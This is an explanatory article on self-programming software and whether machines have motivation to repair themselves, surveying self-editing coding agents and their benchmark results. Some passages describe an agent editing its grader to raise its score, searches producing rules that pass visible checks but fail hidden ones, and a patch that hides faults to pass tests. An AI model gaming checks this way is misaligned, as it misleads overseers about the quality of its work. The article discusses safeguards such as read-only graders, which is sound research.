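# Self-programming software and the problem of artificial motivation

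## What self-programming is, and the argument about motivation

Self-programming is when a running computer system uses its own experience to produce programs that its designers did not write. It is one kind of self-modification, which includes any change a system makes to its own code, settings or learned parameters, whether or not the change is useful. Programs that change their own code are nearly as old as electronic computers. People still disagree about whether anyone can build a program that looks for its own faults and repairs them without being told to, what would make it look for them, and whether there is much reason to build one.

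Self-modifying code is an old technique. The SSEC, a machine IBM demonstrated in January 1948, could alter its own instructions as if they were data, though its programmers rarely used this ability. Later programmers used self-modification to save memory and time. For example, a file-reading routine on the IBM System/360 mainframe might begin with an instruction that does nothing. On its first run, the routine changes that instruction to a jump and opens the file. On every later run, the jump skips the opening step. The Linux operating system still patches its kernel code in memory at start-up to suit the machine's processor, and virus writers use self-modifying code to evade scanners. In cases like these, a programmer worked out both the change and the condition that triggers it in advance.

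In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) sorted self-programming software into three types by how deeply it changes itself. Modification changes how the code looks but not the algorithm. Self-improvement tunes a program against a well-understood measure, and the easy gains tend to run out. A program that speeds up other programs might make itself 20% faster on the first pass, 3% faster on the second, and soon no faster at all. Recursive self-improvement would make each version better at producing the next. Yampolskiy considered the first two common already but knew of no working software that improved itself recursively.

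### A working definition

*Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes a program that composes something new from one that follows a script for altering itself. It describes a system with a finite, fixed set of actions, *A*, that the system can perform directly, such as adding two numbers or moving a motor. A program is a structure of these actions, and self-programming is a process that takes *A* and a goal as input and produces a program that should satisfy the goal. The designers supply the principles for composing programs, and the system works out the details at run time from its interactions with its environment.

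They add three levels, according to how far the process reaches into the system. At level one, the system combines the actions it already has. At level two, it also creates new primitive actions. At level three, it can change the principles that govern how it does this, which may mean replacing some or all of the programs its designers gave it. The regress has to stop somewhere, because some program must govern the changes. Each level makes a system more flexible, but also less stable and harder to analyse. Thórisson and his co-authors say that without good principles to guide it, a self-programming system is worse off than a conventional one, because it has more ways to go wrong.

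The definition excludes automatic programming and most machine learning, though a newcomer might expect it to include both. Most machine learning adjusts the parameters inside a program whose form a person has already fixed, so it doesn't compose a program out of actions. The paper's example is C4.5, an algorithm that learns rules for classifying data. It produces a classifier, but it cannot adapt when its surroundings supply inputs outside the boundaries the programmer set. Automatic programming turns a high-level specification into executable code. It is excluded because the specification already contains everything the finished program will do, so the process amounts to a kind of compiling.

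The boundary of self-programming is not sharp. The same authors count reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which action to take in each situation, as an approach to self-programming, because what it learns can serve as a program. Language models that write code fit the definition fairly well when the user gives only a goal and the system finds by trial what meets it, but when the user spells out every requirement, the model is doing something close to automatic programming.

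In every version, the goal is an input. The definition doesn't specify where the goal comes from, although the authors list whether goals are "externally imposed or internally generated" among their design questions. They take all goals as given in reinforcement learning and in genetic programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection. In two less familiar systems, Wang's NARS and Nivel's Ikon Flux, goals that the system derives along the way may become logically independent of its original goals.

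### What an AI agent could rewrite

Most of the present argument concerns AI agents. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula Agent = Model + Harness. The model is a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its weights, the numbers it has learned, determine what it produces. The harness is the ordinary code around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes this loop. The harness gives the model the current state of the task, checks the output for a tool request, runs the tool, returns the result, and repeats until the task seems complete. Many harnesses also run tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether a program gives the right results for known inputs.

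The harness is the easy part to rewrite, because it is mostly text in files. *Harness^2* (2026) splits a harness into eight components, including the standing instructions, a memory of lasting facts, written procedures for special tasks, and plug-ins that intercept the model's tool calls. Each component is a file, so changing the agent means editing text, and a person can read and undo the edits. The model may not follow a standing instruction, whereas a plug-in enforces the behaviour.

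*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) holds the model's weights fixed and lets only the harness change. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an agent that edits its own codebase, and treats rewriting the agent's training scripts as a future possibility. The split between weights and harness is blurring somewhat, since developers now train some models while they run in a particular harness, and the behaviour of those models depends partly on that harness's code.

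An agent can also rewrite its tests if it has write access to their folder. Shah and Kathrotia want the grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's reach, because otherwise the agent can end up editing the grader to get a higher score.

The three levels of self-programming map onto these parts fairly well. An agent that strings existing commands into a script for the task at hand is at level one. If it saves the script as a tool for later use, it has something like a new primitive action, which is level two. Level three would mean changing its procedure for writing and judging such scripts. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) adds that the code an agent writes does not replace the larger harness that people designed, which still governs which code may run, which to trust and which to keep.

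### A program that repairs itself

A toy program shows how the parts of self-repair work together. It decides whether a year is a leap year, and it stores its rule as text so that it can replace the rule while running. The rule has a defect, meaning a difference between what a program does and what a standard requires. Here the standard is a table that correctly lists whether each of four years is a leap year.

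```python
table = {2023: False, 2024: True, 1900: False, 2000: True}
rule = "year % 4 == 0"              # true if 4 divides the year

def score(r):                       # evaluator
    return sum(eval(r, {"year": y}) == answer
               for y, answer in table.items())

def repair():
    global rule
    if score(rule) == len(table):   # detector: any wrong answers?
        return
    for candidate in variants(rule):         # proposer
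        if score(candidate) > score(rule):   # acceptance rule
            rule = candidate
            return
```

The detector checks whether the current rule gets any year in the table wrong. The proposer, a routine named `variants`, builds altered rules from a few actions: take a remainder, compare two numbers, or join conditions with "and" or "or". The evaluator scores each candidate by counting its right answers. The acceptance rule is the condition for replacing the old code with a candidate, which here is a strictly higher score.

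The starting rule, "divisible by 4", gets 1900 wrong, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The rule scores 3 out of 4. Suppose the proposer first generates "divisible by 4 and not by 100". This rule gets 1900 right but 2000 wrong, so the score is still 3 and the old rule stays. A later candidate, "divisible by 4, and either not divisible by 100 or divisible by 400", scores 4 and replaces the old rule. This is a very small example of level-one self-programming, as Thórisson and his co-authors define it.

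Shah and Kathrotia describe a cycle of the same shape for whole agents: diagnose failures, propose edits, validate the candidates, deploy the one that passes. Stripped of some notation, their version of the problem is to

maximise E[*R*(*τ*)] over harnesses *h*, subject to E[*C*(*τ*)] ≤ *B* and *G*(*h*, *h*₀) = 1.

Here *τ* is the record of one attempt at a task, and E is the average over tasks and attempts. *R* is 1 if an outside checker passes the attempt and 0 if not. *C* is the amount of text the model processes during the attempt, and *B* is the budget for *C*. The acceptance rule *G* equals 1 only if the altered code actually runs and the new harness does no worse than the original, *h*₀, on tasks the designers kept out of the search.

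Nothing in the toy program calls `repair`, so the program will keep misjudging 1900 even though it contains a routine that could fix the error. A person, a crash or a timer could trigger the routine. Such timers are in ordinary use. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that Fortune (2026) described as a kind of digital employee. According to its documentation, a "heartbeat" gives the model a turn every 30 minutes by default so that it can raise anything needing attention. A person still chose the 30 minutes, and much of the dispute is about whether a timer set by a person counts as the program's own initiative.

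The toy's standard for "better" also comes from outside it. Without 1900 in the table, the faulty rule scores 3 out of 3, so by the only standard available there is no defect to detect. With 1900 in the table, the rule "divisible by 4 and not equal to 1900" scores 4 out of 4 and is shorter than the correct rule, but it is wrong about 2100. A proposer that tries short candidates first would install it. Shah and Kathrotia describe the full-sized equivalent, in which a search produces programs that are little more than lookup tables, pass every visible check and fail on hidden inputs. Testing on a hidden year would catch the bad leap-year rule, but only if someone thought to hide a year like 2100. In Shah and Kathrotia's formula, too, the search varies only *h*, while people choose the checker, the budget, the acceptance rule and the tasks.

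With more general software, it may not even be clear what to put in the table. Yampolskiy observes that a gain in one domain may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to call a new version an improvement. The rejected candidate that fixed 1900 but broke 2000 is a small example. Whether it is better than the original depends on which year the user cares about, and skill at proposing rules can't settle that.

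### The argument in four premises

The argument about motivation starts from the missing call to `repair`. Artificial motivation, in the broad sense, is whatever in a machine starts, directs and sustains activity without a new instruction from a person. According to the argument, self-repairing software lacks this. The four-premise version below is a reconstruction, and no single author has stated it as their position.

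1. People can build self-programming software today.
2. Software that finds and fixes its own problems must have something that works as motivation.
3. Motivation is the part that nobody can yet supply.
4. Few people have a reason to supply it.

If all four hold, the world lacks software that looks after itself unprompted, and better code generation alone will not bring it about.

The first premise has defenders. Sheng and Padmanabhan (2022), in *Self-Programming Artificial Intelligence Using Code-Generating Language Models*, claimed the first practical implementation, a code-writing model that altered its own source code to perform better. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Peter Steinberger, who created that agent, says, "People talk about self-modifying software, I just built it." He gave the agent knowledge of its own source code, harness and documentation, so that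 a user who dislikes a feature can ask for a change and the agent will edit its own software. He also debugged the agent by asking it what error it saw and telling it to read the source and find the problem. His account is decent evidence for the premise, though it comes from the builder. It also illustrates the missing call, since a person's request sets off each change he describes.

A discussion on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, illustrates the points in dispute. The opening post, *We need to revisit AI rewriting its source code*, bases its argument on programming tools, not language models. One tool, BPF, lets ordinary programs run code inside the Linux kernel. Another, Cassette.jl, injects new behaviour into the Julia programming language's compiler as it works. The poster argued that programmers can use these tools to write code that modifies itself,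 the way it is compiled and the environment that runs it, even where the original software wasn't designed to allow any of this.

A reader objected that self-modifying code has been possible for about as long as digital computers have existed, and asked what was newly possible. The poster conceded this but argued that the technique had become practical, with toolchains and uses, and predicted that tens to hundreds of people would soon be doing it as their day job. The poster thought a single research group could now run a very simple experiment with a formal specification, a little learning and self-modification at one or more levels. Another participant doubted that an experiment with current AI would reveal anything not already obvious, and thought safe self-modification posed much the same problems as safe learning, since learning also changes a system.

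The participants in the exchange disagreed about whether anything important had changed, but none denied that self-modifying code works. The examples in the post don't fully support the first premise. BPF and Cassette.jl let a programmer inspect or change running software, but neither writes a program to meet a given goal. The code-writing agents are better evidence of self-programming in this stricter sense.

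The second premise has no such defender, although some older writing on software comes close. In *Conscientious Software*, Gabriel and Goldman complained that software ships "oblivious to its surroundings and its own welfare", and wanted programs that monitor themselves, test themselves continually and recover from their errors. Although this resembles a call for motivation, they proposed an architecture that separates the software that does the work from the software that keeps the system alive. In the toy, the leap-year rule would belong to the first part and `repair` to the second, along with something to keep `repair` running. If a standing routine of this kind counts as motivation, the second premise is true but fairly trivial, and the third is hard to defend because engineers can already write such routines. If motivation has to mean more than that, the third premise becomes more plausible,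 but the second still needs an argument.

Two similar claims are easy to confuse with the third premise, which is that motivation is absent. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) separates the ability to self-improve from having a reason to, a distinction the whole argument needs. But he is writing about systems that already pursue goals, and he argues that those goals would give them reason to hold back, since an improved successor might threaten the original. Such systems would have a motive against self-improvement rather than no motive. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on AI risk from If Anyone Builds It, says that AIs by default lack all of the human motivational machinery. It then discusses the stranger drives they might have instead, so its claim is about which motives a machine has. A program with no human feelings might still have something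 that leads it to work on its own bugs.

The fourth premise is about people, and it could be false even if the other three were true. *Toward architecting self-coding information systems* (2026) proposes systems that generate part of their own source code and use it while they run. The expected benefits it lists are commercial: changes reach users sooner, the system makes them itself, and they cost less than human work. These benefits are predicted in a design proposal, not measured, and they concern software that changes itself to meet new requirements, which is a wider job than looking for its own defects. Still, anyone who holds the fourth premise has to explain why a software company would pass up these benefits.

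## Programs that rewrite their own code

The best evidence for the first premise comes from coding agents that edit their own harnesses and keep the edits. Researchers have published several such agents since 2023, most with scores from before and after the edits. The agents vary widely in how much of themselves they can change, and an early one presented as self-editing could change very little.

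### Early attempts

Sheng and Padmanabhan's model, which they called the first practical self-programming AI, was a small neural network that turns one text into another. It rewrote a few lines of source code that set four numbers: the number of layers in each of the network's two halves, the number of attention heads (units that work out which parts of the input bear on each other), and the width of the inner layers. They trained it to edit using generated pairs of such snippets, where the second snippet randomly changed one of the four numbers in the first. Then they gave the network its own definition and had it write eight altered versions. A fixed procedure threw out any version that crashed, trained the others briefly, and kept the one with the lowest error if it beat the original. They repeated this for ten rounds. In the example they print, the width goes from 1,024 to 1,331.

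These edits are arguably trivial. Sheng and Padmanabhan describe the process as "more or less random", and a short script that nudged the same four numbers would have produced much the same candidates. Any improvement came from testing them. Improvement was also measured oddly, by the network's error at predicting the random edits in its training data, so a lower error meant that it imitated random editing better, not that it chose better edits. Adjusting four settings also does not count as self-programming under the definition that Thórisson and his co-authors give. The network could make larger changes when it wrote image classifiers, such as adding whole layers, and accuracy on a standard set of small photographs rose from 20% to 70%. However, it was then writing other programs, not rewriting its own code.

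A general-purpose language model can propose any change that it can write down. In *Self-Taught Optimizer*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short "improver", a program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several rewrites, and returns the one that scores best. They then gave the improver its own code to improve, and scored each version by how well it improved other programs. Later versions did better than the original when the model was GPT-4, but worse when it was the weaker GPT-3.5. The improver is a small program, but it does rewrite its own procedure for rewriting programs. Zelikman and colleagues did not call this full recursive self-improvement, because the model's weights did not change.

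### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A program that is good at improving test programs may not be good at improving itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a coding agent whose own harness is a code repository, so fixing other software and changing itself both involve editing a repository. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would make a change only after proving it beneficial, but it tests changes instead of requiring proof.

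The experiments started from one deliberately simple agent. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed frozen, and had two tools. One ran shell commands, and the other could only display or overwrite whole files. The tests came from two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified collects real problem reports from open-source Python projects, and the agent has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot consists mostly of smaller programming tasks in several languages.

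The system keeps an archive of every working agent so far. At each iteration it picks parents from the archive at random, with chances proportional to the weight

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*),

where *α* is the share of tasks the agent solved and *n* is the number of working children it already has. The left-hand factor favours strong agents, and the right-hand one favours agents that the search has neglected. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine working children its weight is down to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20%. The weight never reaches zero, so the search can return to an old branch.

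A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses one of the parent's failures. It is given the parent's code, the log of the failed task, the hidden tests and their results, and it writes a feature request for one general improvement. The parent carries out the request on its own code, and the altered copy is the child. Because o1 is given the hidden tests, its request could in principle include hard-coding the answers. Zhang and colleagues read logs and edits and found no sign of this.

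The child first attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on SWE-bench the best performers go on to a total of 200. A child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, even if it doesn't beat its parent. This rule is deliberately looser than the one in the leap-year program, which accepted only improvements. In the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent, the score twice dropped below the parent's before a later descendant did better.

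After 80 iterations the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench sample, up from 20.0%. On the full Polyglot set the rise was from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the useful edits were mundane. The agent gained a way to view part of a file and to replace one string in it, and it learned to make several attempts and have a model pick the best. Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts of the method removed. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, on the samples used in the search:

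| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent does all the editing | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |

When the starting agent did all the editing, and so never benefited from its own improvements, the search still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. More than half of the gain therefore came from trying many edits and keeping the results. The remaining 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot can be attributed to self-modification in the strict sense, and they are fairly good evidence that a better agent makes a better editor. Survival rates also support this, since 51.3% of the child agents could still edit code in the full system, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent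 did the editing. However, the full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, roughly twice as much as the run with a fixed editor, so some of its lead may be due to the higher spending.

The evolved harnesses also improved results with other models, but the gains varied. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the harness evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original. The harness evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini added only about one percentage point with either Claude model.

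### Which version to edit, and on what evidence

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) used a simpler method at about the same time. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, an agent edits its own code, and the best version so far makes the next edit. They reported that its score rose from 17% to 53% on a sample of SWE-bench Verified. When Zhang and colleagues imitated this rule inside their own system, it reached 39.7%, about ten points below the 50% reached by their full search. The 53% and the 50% come from different agents and different samples, so comparing them doesn't show which method is better.

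Picking the best scorer can fail because an agent's own score may be a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. Wang and colleagues (2026) designed the Huxley-Gödel Machine to address this by pooling an agent's results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks but its children solve only 8 of 40, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its children solve 28 of 40. If both have the same number of working children, the Darwin Gödel Machine ranks A higher. The Huxley-Gödel Machine ranks B higher, because B's pooled result is 32 out of 50 and A's is 14 out of 50.

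In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the machine draws a random number for each agent from the distribution Beta(*κ*(1 + *s*), *κ*(1 + *f*)), where *s* and *f* are the pooled successes and failures and *κ* sets how much it explores. It then edits the agent with the highest draw. Always choosing the highest pooled success rate would neglect agents with few results, but here their distributions are wide, so a barely tested agent is sometimes chosen. The machine also allots test tasks one at a time and concentrates them on promising agents.

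Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, ran the two machines from the same starting harness on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software jobs. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the Darwin Gödel Machine improved from 60.0% to 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine to 88.3%, averaged over three runs each, a difference of one task. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the Darwin Gödel Machine scored higher. Judging by descendants did save time, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine's DeepSeek runs took about 16 hours on average, compared with 43 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

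The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps this way of choosing parents but changes the evidence used for each edit. In the earlier machines, an edit starts from one failed attempt at one task. Liu and colleagues added two kinds of edit that draw on the archive. A "reaction-norm mutation" is based on a mistake that recurs across one agent's attempts at different tasks. A "cross-lineage hybridization" is based on a comparison between an agent's failed attempt and another branch's attempt at the same task. The failing agent adapts what worked in the other attempt to its own code, without copying the other agent's files.

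Their argument for comparison is that it rules out suspects. Suppose a task needs five abilities, and an agent fails it because one of them is faulty. An edit aimed at random among the five hits the fault one time in five. Now the agent fails another task that shares only two of those abilities, and the same fault is to blame. The suspects are down to two, and the odds are one in two. In general the chance of a fix is

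*p* = *s* × (faulty abilities among the suspects ÷ all suspects),

where *s* is now the chance of repairing a fault once the edit targets it. Liu and colleagues prove that both kinds of comparison raise *p*, but only in a simplified model in which a harness is a list of separate abilities and the comparison never misleads. Real harnesses are messier. Two failures may have nothing in common, and then a comparison sends the editor after a pattern that isn't there.

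In the experiments, each method got 200 task evaluations and 24 edits and used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 68.3% to 78.3%, compared with 73.3% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, it rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, compared with 77.9%. Removing the reaction-norm edits cut the Polyglot score to 79.7%, and removing hybridization cut it to 74.6%. The version without hybridization scored lower than the Huxley-Gödel Machine, even though it still had a kind of edit that the older machine lacks. Luck probably accounts for several points in either direction, and Liu and colleagues concede that their budget allowed few repeat runs.

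### Self-editing without a test score

All the machines above spend most of their effort testing candidates. Ren and colleagues, in a paper dated 17 November 2026, asked whether an agent could do without the tests. In their method, ELITE, the agent reads its source code and the record of its earlier edits. It writes seven proposals, each describing a limitation and a remedy, and carries out each on a separate copy of itself. Ordinary scripts discard any copy that fails to compile or breaks a required interface. The model reads the surviving copies, works out which changes complement, duplicate or contradict each other, and writes one new version that combines the compatible ones.

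A new version replaces the old one only if it passes a stricter set of the same checks and a short trial of its tool calls and main loop. The process doesn't use benchmark results. The idea of what makes a better agent comes from the model's reading of the code, guided by prompts that people wrote.

This worked about as well as testing. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ELITE went from 60.0% to 85.6% on the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, in about five hours and for about $8. The Darwin Gödel Machine cost $45 and the Huxley-Gödel Machine $30. The comparison also favors the older machines, because Ren and colleagues scored them on the same tasks that had guided their search. On samples from SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, which none of the three had used, ELITE gained 9.3 and 5.3 points. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 1.3 and 0.7, and the Darwin Gödel Machine lost about a point on each.

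Much of the older machines' 27 or 28 points therefore looks like adaptation to 60 particular tasks. This seems at odds with an earlier result from Zhang and colleagues, whose SWE-bench harness doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot, from 14.2% to 28.9%. One possible reason is that the older models had more to gain from basic conveniences, such as editing part of a file, which help with any coding task.

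ELITE does without scores, but it still needs the simple checks. When Ren and colleagues removed the scripts, the average on SWE-bench Pro was 59.4%, slightly worse than the agent they had started with. Testing is still better for getting a high score on a known set of tasks. A variant that ran each of the seven copies on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best reached 91.7%, though it did worse than ELITE on the other two benchmarks.

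### Agents that change themselves at work

The systems described so far edit themselves in a separate phase, before the finished agent starts work. Live-SWE-agent (Xia and colleagues, 2025) instead writes new tools for itself while it is resolving a software problem, which puts it at level two of self-programming. Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues point out in *Exo* (2026) that the loop that runs the agent stays fixed.

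Exo lets the agent edit nearly all of its harness in the middle of a task, including its tools, prompts, memory, the rules for what to show the model, and the rules for when to attempt another improvement. A bad edit could disable the code needed to undo it, so Exo keeps a small core out of the agent's reach. The core holds an append-only record of everything the agent has done, stored credentials, and a "guardian" that controls whether a new version takes over. By default, the guardian checks only that the new version builds.

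The gains from Exo are mostly lower costs. One trial used AppWorld, a set of everyday requests involving apps, such as working out payments between roommates. The agent practised on 50 tasks with feedback, then did 100 related tasks without it. It passed 96.9% of them, the same as when it could not edit itself, but at $0.141 per task instead of $0.359. Including practice, the total cost was 43% lower. In one run, the savings had covered the cost of editing by the ninth task. In another trial, Krentsel and colleagues tested agents in the online game RuneScape. Ten minutes into a combat-training goal that took hours, Exo had spent two to three times as much as either of two ordinary harnesses, largely on building a tool that fights in batches. By the end, it had spent about half as much as either.

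The investment is wasted when the work isn't repetitive. When the goal was to complete as many different quests as possible, Exo cost $0.28 per quest point, while the ordinary harnesses cost $0.24 and $0.21. GPT-5 mini, a weaker model, got no clear benefit on AppWorld because it made few edits and then didn't use the tools it had built. Krentsel and colleagues conclude that a model needs some minimum ability to benefit from editing itself, which is consistent with the *Self-Taught Optimizer* results under GPT-3.5.

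Ouroboros is the agent that goes furthest in running its own upkeep. Roman Yampolskiy, who in 2015 knew of no working software that improved itself recursively, is one of the people behind it. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that can alter its own core code, provided that each change passes review by a panel of language models. Self-improvement is one of the agent's tasks, and finishing one round can schedule the next. The best-documented copy, Hope, had been running for 161 days by 6 August 2026. It talks to the public through channels such as Telegram, email and voice calls, and a background loop can start maintenance work without a recent request.

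Hope's repository had received 1,085 self-modification commits by then, 94.2% of them written by the agent. Some fixed real defects. After people noticed that the agent occasionally sent the same message twice, it traced the cause and added a guard. When its long self-reviews kept aborting, it found that they exceeded the amount of text the model could take, and it rebuilt the step that assembles the material. The review panel blocked 63.5% of recent attempts at self-modification.

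Razzhigaev and colleagues report no measurement of whether all this made Hope better. Their benchmark scores come from frozen versions of Ouroboros with evolution switched off, and they don't compare an early version with a late one. On two benchmarks, Ouroboros scored about the same as a commercial harness running the same model. It scored 58.2% against 59.4% for Codex on SWE-bench Pro, and 78.2% against 78.8% for Claude Code on GAIA, a set of questions that call for tools and web searches. It beat published rivals on three other benchmarks. These scores are evidence of good engineering, whether by people or by the software itself, and the 1,085 commits are evidence of continuing change, but neither establishes that the software kept improving.

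### Changing the weights

None of the agents above change the weights of the models they run on. Zhang and colleagues mention computing cost as a reason not to. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), ranks changes by depth, from stored notes and tools, through the structure of the harness, to the weights. Deeper changes can affect more decisions and are harder to trace or reverse, which is a practical reason to prefer changing the harness.

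A model can nonetheless help to change its own weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes its own training material. The model writes notes on a passage, such as a list of its implications, and a standard training routine adjusts the weights to fit the notes. The researchers then asked the altered model questions about the passage without showing it the text, and trained the model to write more of the kind of notes that had led to right answers. Accuracy rose to 47.0%, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. When the model was trained on one passage after another, though, it tended to forget the earlier ones. This is self-modification but not self-programming, because the model writes only the training material and an ordinary training program changes the weights.

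### Whether the gains continue

In the coding agents, only the harness improves, and how much this matters depends heavily on the model inside it. When Ren and colleagues put DeepSeek-V4-Flash into the Darwin Gödel Machine's simple starting harness, it solved 64.0% of their sample of SWE-bench Verified before any self-editing. Zhang and colleagues' best agent needed 80 iterations to reach 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison is rough, because the samples differ and Qwen-3.7-Plus solved only 48.0% in the same harness. Still, swapping in a newer model can evidently raise scores as much as weeks of self-modification, and none of these agents produced its own newer model. The harness also matters, as shown by the rise from 19.0% to 59.5% with an unchanged Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

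The clearest record of how gains develop comes from an ELITE run that Ren and colleagues scored only after it had finished. The first accepted edit raised the agent's score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four more accepted edits added a net five points, with two drops along the way, and the other five of the ten generations changed nothing. Yampolskiy expected a similar pattern from ordinary self-improvement, with the easy gains coming first. The test's maximum score can't fully explain the slowdown, because other variants scored higher on the same 60 tasks.

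When Ren and colleagues began instead with mini-swe-agent, an established harness, and Claude Opus 5.5, the score didn't jump early. The first accepted edit added less than two points, and the score then climbed from 73.3% to 80.0% by the third edit and 83.3% by the sixth. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the full search also kept producing improvements after the version with a fixed editor had leveled off, though Zhang and colleagues leave open what a longer run would do. So gains can build on one another for a while, but none of these runs shows the sustained speed-up expected from recursive self-improvement.

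Few studies are designed to detect whether an agent's updates to itself improve it overall. Zhou and colleagues argue that a study should compare the updated agent with a frozen copy, under matched conditions, on tasks not used in the updates, and should report what got worse as well as what got better. They find that most evaluations still measure success on single tasks. The ELITE transfer tests and Exo's comparison with an agent that couldn't edit itself come reasonably close to this standard. A test for recursion would be stricter. It would give an early and a late version of the agent the same agent to edit, then compare the agents they produce. The fixed-editor run in the Darwin Gödel Machine study approximates such a test, and it had a modest positive result.

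On this evidence, people can build self-programming software today, if the term covers an agent that rewrites its harness. Most of these agents reach at least level two on the scale of Thórisson and his co-authors. Those that also rewrite the code they use for editing reach level three only in part, because some fixed procedure always decides which versions survive. People set the objective in every case. Only Ouroboros starts its loop without a person's request, and only after people have set it going.

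| System | What it may rewrite | What stays fixed | Who chose the objective | Who starts the loop | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and Padmanabhan's model | Four settings in its own definition | Training data, selection procedure | Designers | Designers | Below one |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver program | Weights, scoring method | Designers | Designers | Three in part |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Harness | Weights, archive rules, benchmark | Designers | Designers | Three in part |
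| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Harness | Weights, selection rule, benchmark | Designers | Designers | Three in part |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Harness | Weights, search rules, benchmark | Designers | Designers | Three in part |
| Live-SWE-agent | Its set of tools | Weights, agent loop | User, by setting a task | The agent, during a user's task | Two |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Harness | Weights, search rules, benchmark | Designers | Designers | Three in part |
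| Ouroboros | Harness, including core code | Weights (it can switch models), spending cap, emergency stop | Designers set the principles; the agent picks the changes | People at first; later the agent can schedule its own rounds | Three in part |
| ELITE | Harness | Weights, validity checks | Designers, through prompts | Designers | Three in part |
| Exo | Harness, including its rules for improving | Weights, history, guardian | User, by setting a task | The agent during a user's task, or a set review after it | Three in part |
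| Self-Adapting Language Models | Weights, through training notes it writes | Training routine, scoring method | Designers | Designers | None: it composes no programs |

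## How a program can find and repair its own defects

Before a program can repair itself, something has to show that it has gone wrong. The leap-year program relied on a table of correct answers, so a fault could go undetected if the table lacked the year that would reveal it. Most software has this problem on a larger scale because it runs on inputs that nobody has listed.

### A defect needs a standard

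Consider a function that averages a day's temperature readings, along with three tests for it:

```python
def mean(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)

tests = [([4], 4), ([2, 4], 3), ([1, 2, 6], 3)]
```

The function passes all three tests, so a repair routine that ran them every night would find nothing to fix. But if the sensor fails for a day and sends nothing, the list is empty, `len(xs)` is 0, and the program stops with a division-by-zero error, which is the first sign of the defect.

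The error raised when the program averages an empty list may not be a defect. The average of no numbers is undefined, and Python's statistics library also raises an error in this case. A programmer who wants bad input to stop the program would call this correct behaviour, but someone whose weather page has gone blank would call it a defect.

Suppose the repair routine now adds a fourth test, which requires only that an empty list cause no error, and installs this patch:

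```python
def mean(xs):
    try:
        return sum(xs) / len(xs)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

The patch passes all four tests, but it returns an average of 0 degrees for a day with no readings, which looks like real data. It also hides faults by giving wrong answers where the program used to crash. When given a list with one reading stored as text, such as `[21, 23, "22"]`, the old function stopped with an error, but the new one returns 0.

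Several standards are available for judging the function, and they disagree even about this small example:

| Standard | Original function, empty list | Patched function, `[21, 23, "22"]` |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Defect | No defect |
| Tests | Defect, once someone adds the fourth test | No defect |
| A specification: "raise an error if there is no valid average" | No defect | Defect |
| Past behaviour | No defect, since nothing has changed | Defect, since it used to raise an error |
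| User complaints | Defect, if the blank page bothers someone | Defect, if someone notices the zero |
| The system's own prediction of about 22 degrees | Defect, since no number came back | Defect, since 0 is far from 22 |

Crashes are the easiest sign of a defect to use, because nobody has to describe what the program is for, but a program can give plausible wrong answers without crashing. Comparing the program's behaviour with its past behaviour catches new faults but misses old ones. Checking against a prediction would catch the false zero here, but it would also flag a real cold snap, and the mismatch alone doesn't show whether the fault lies in the code, the sensor or the prediction.

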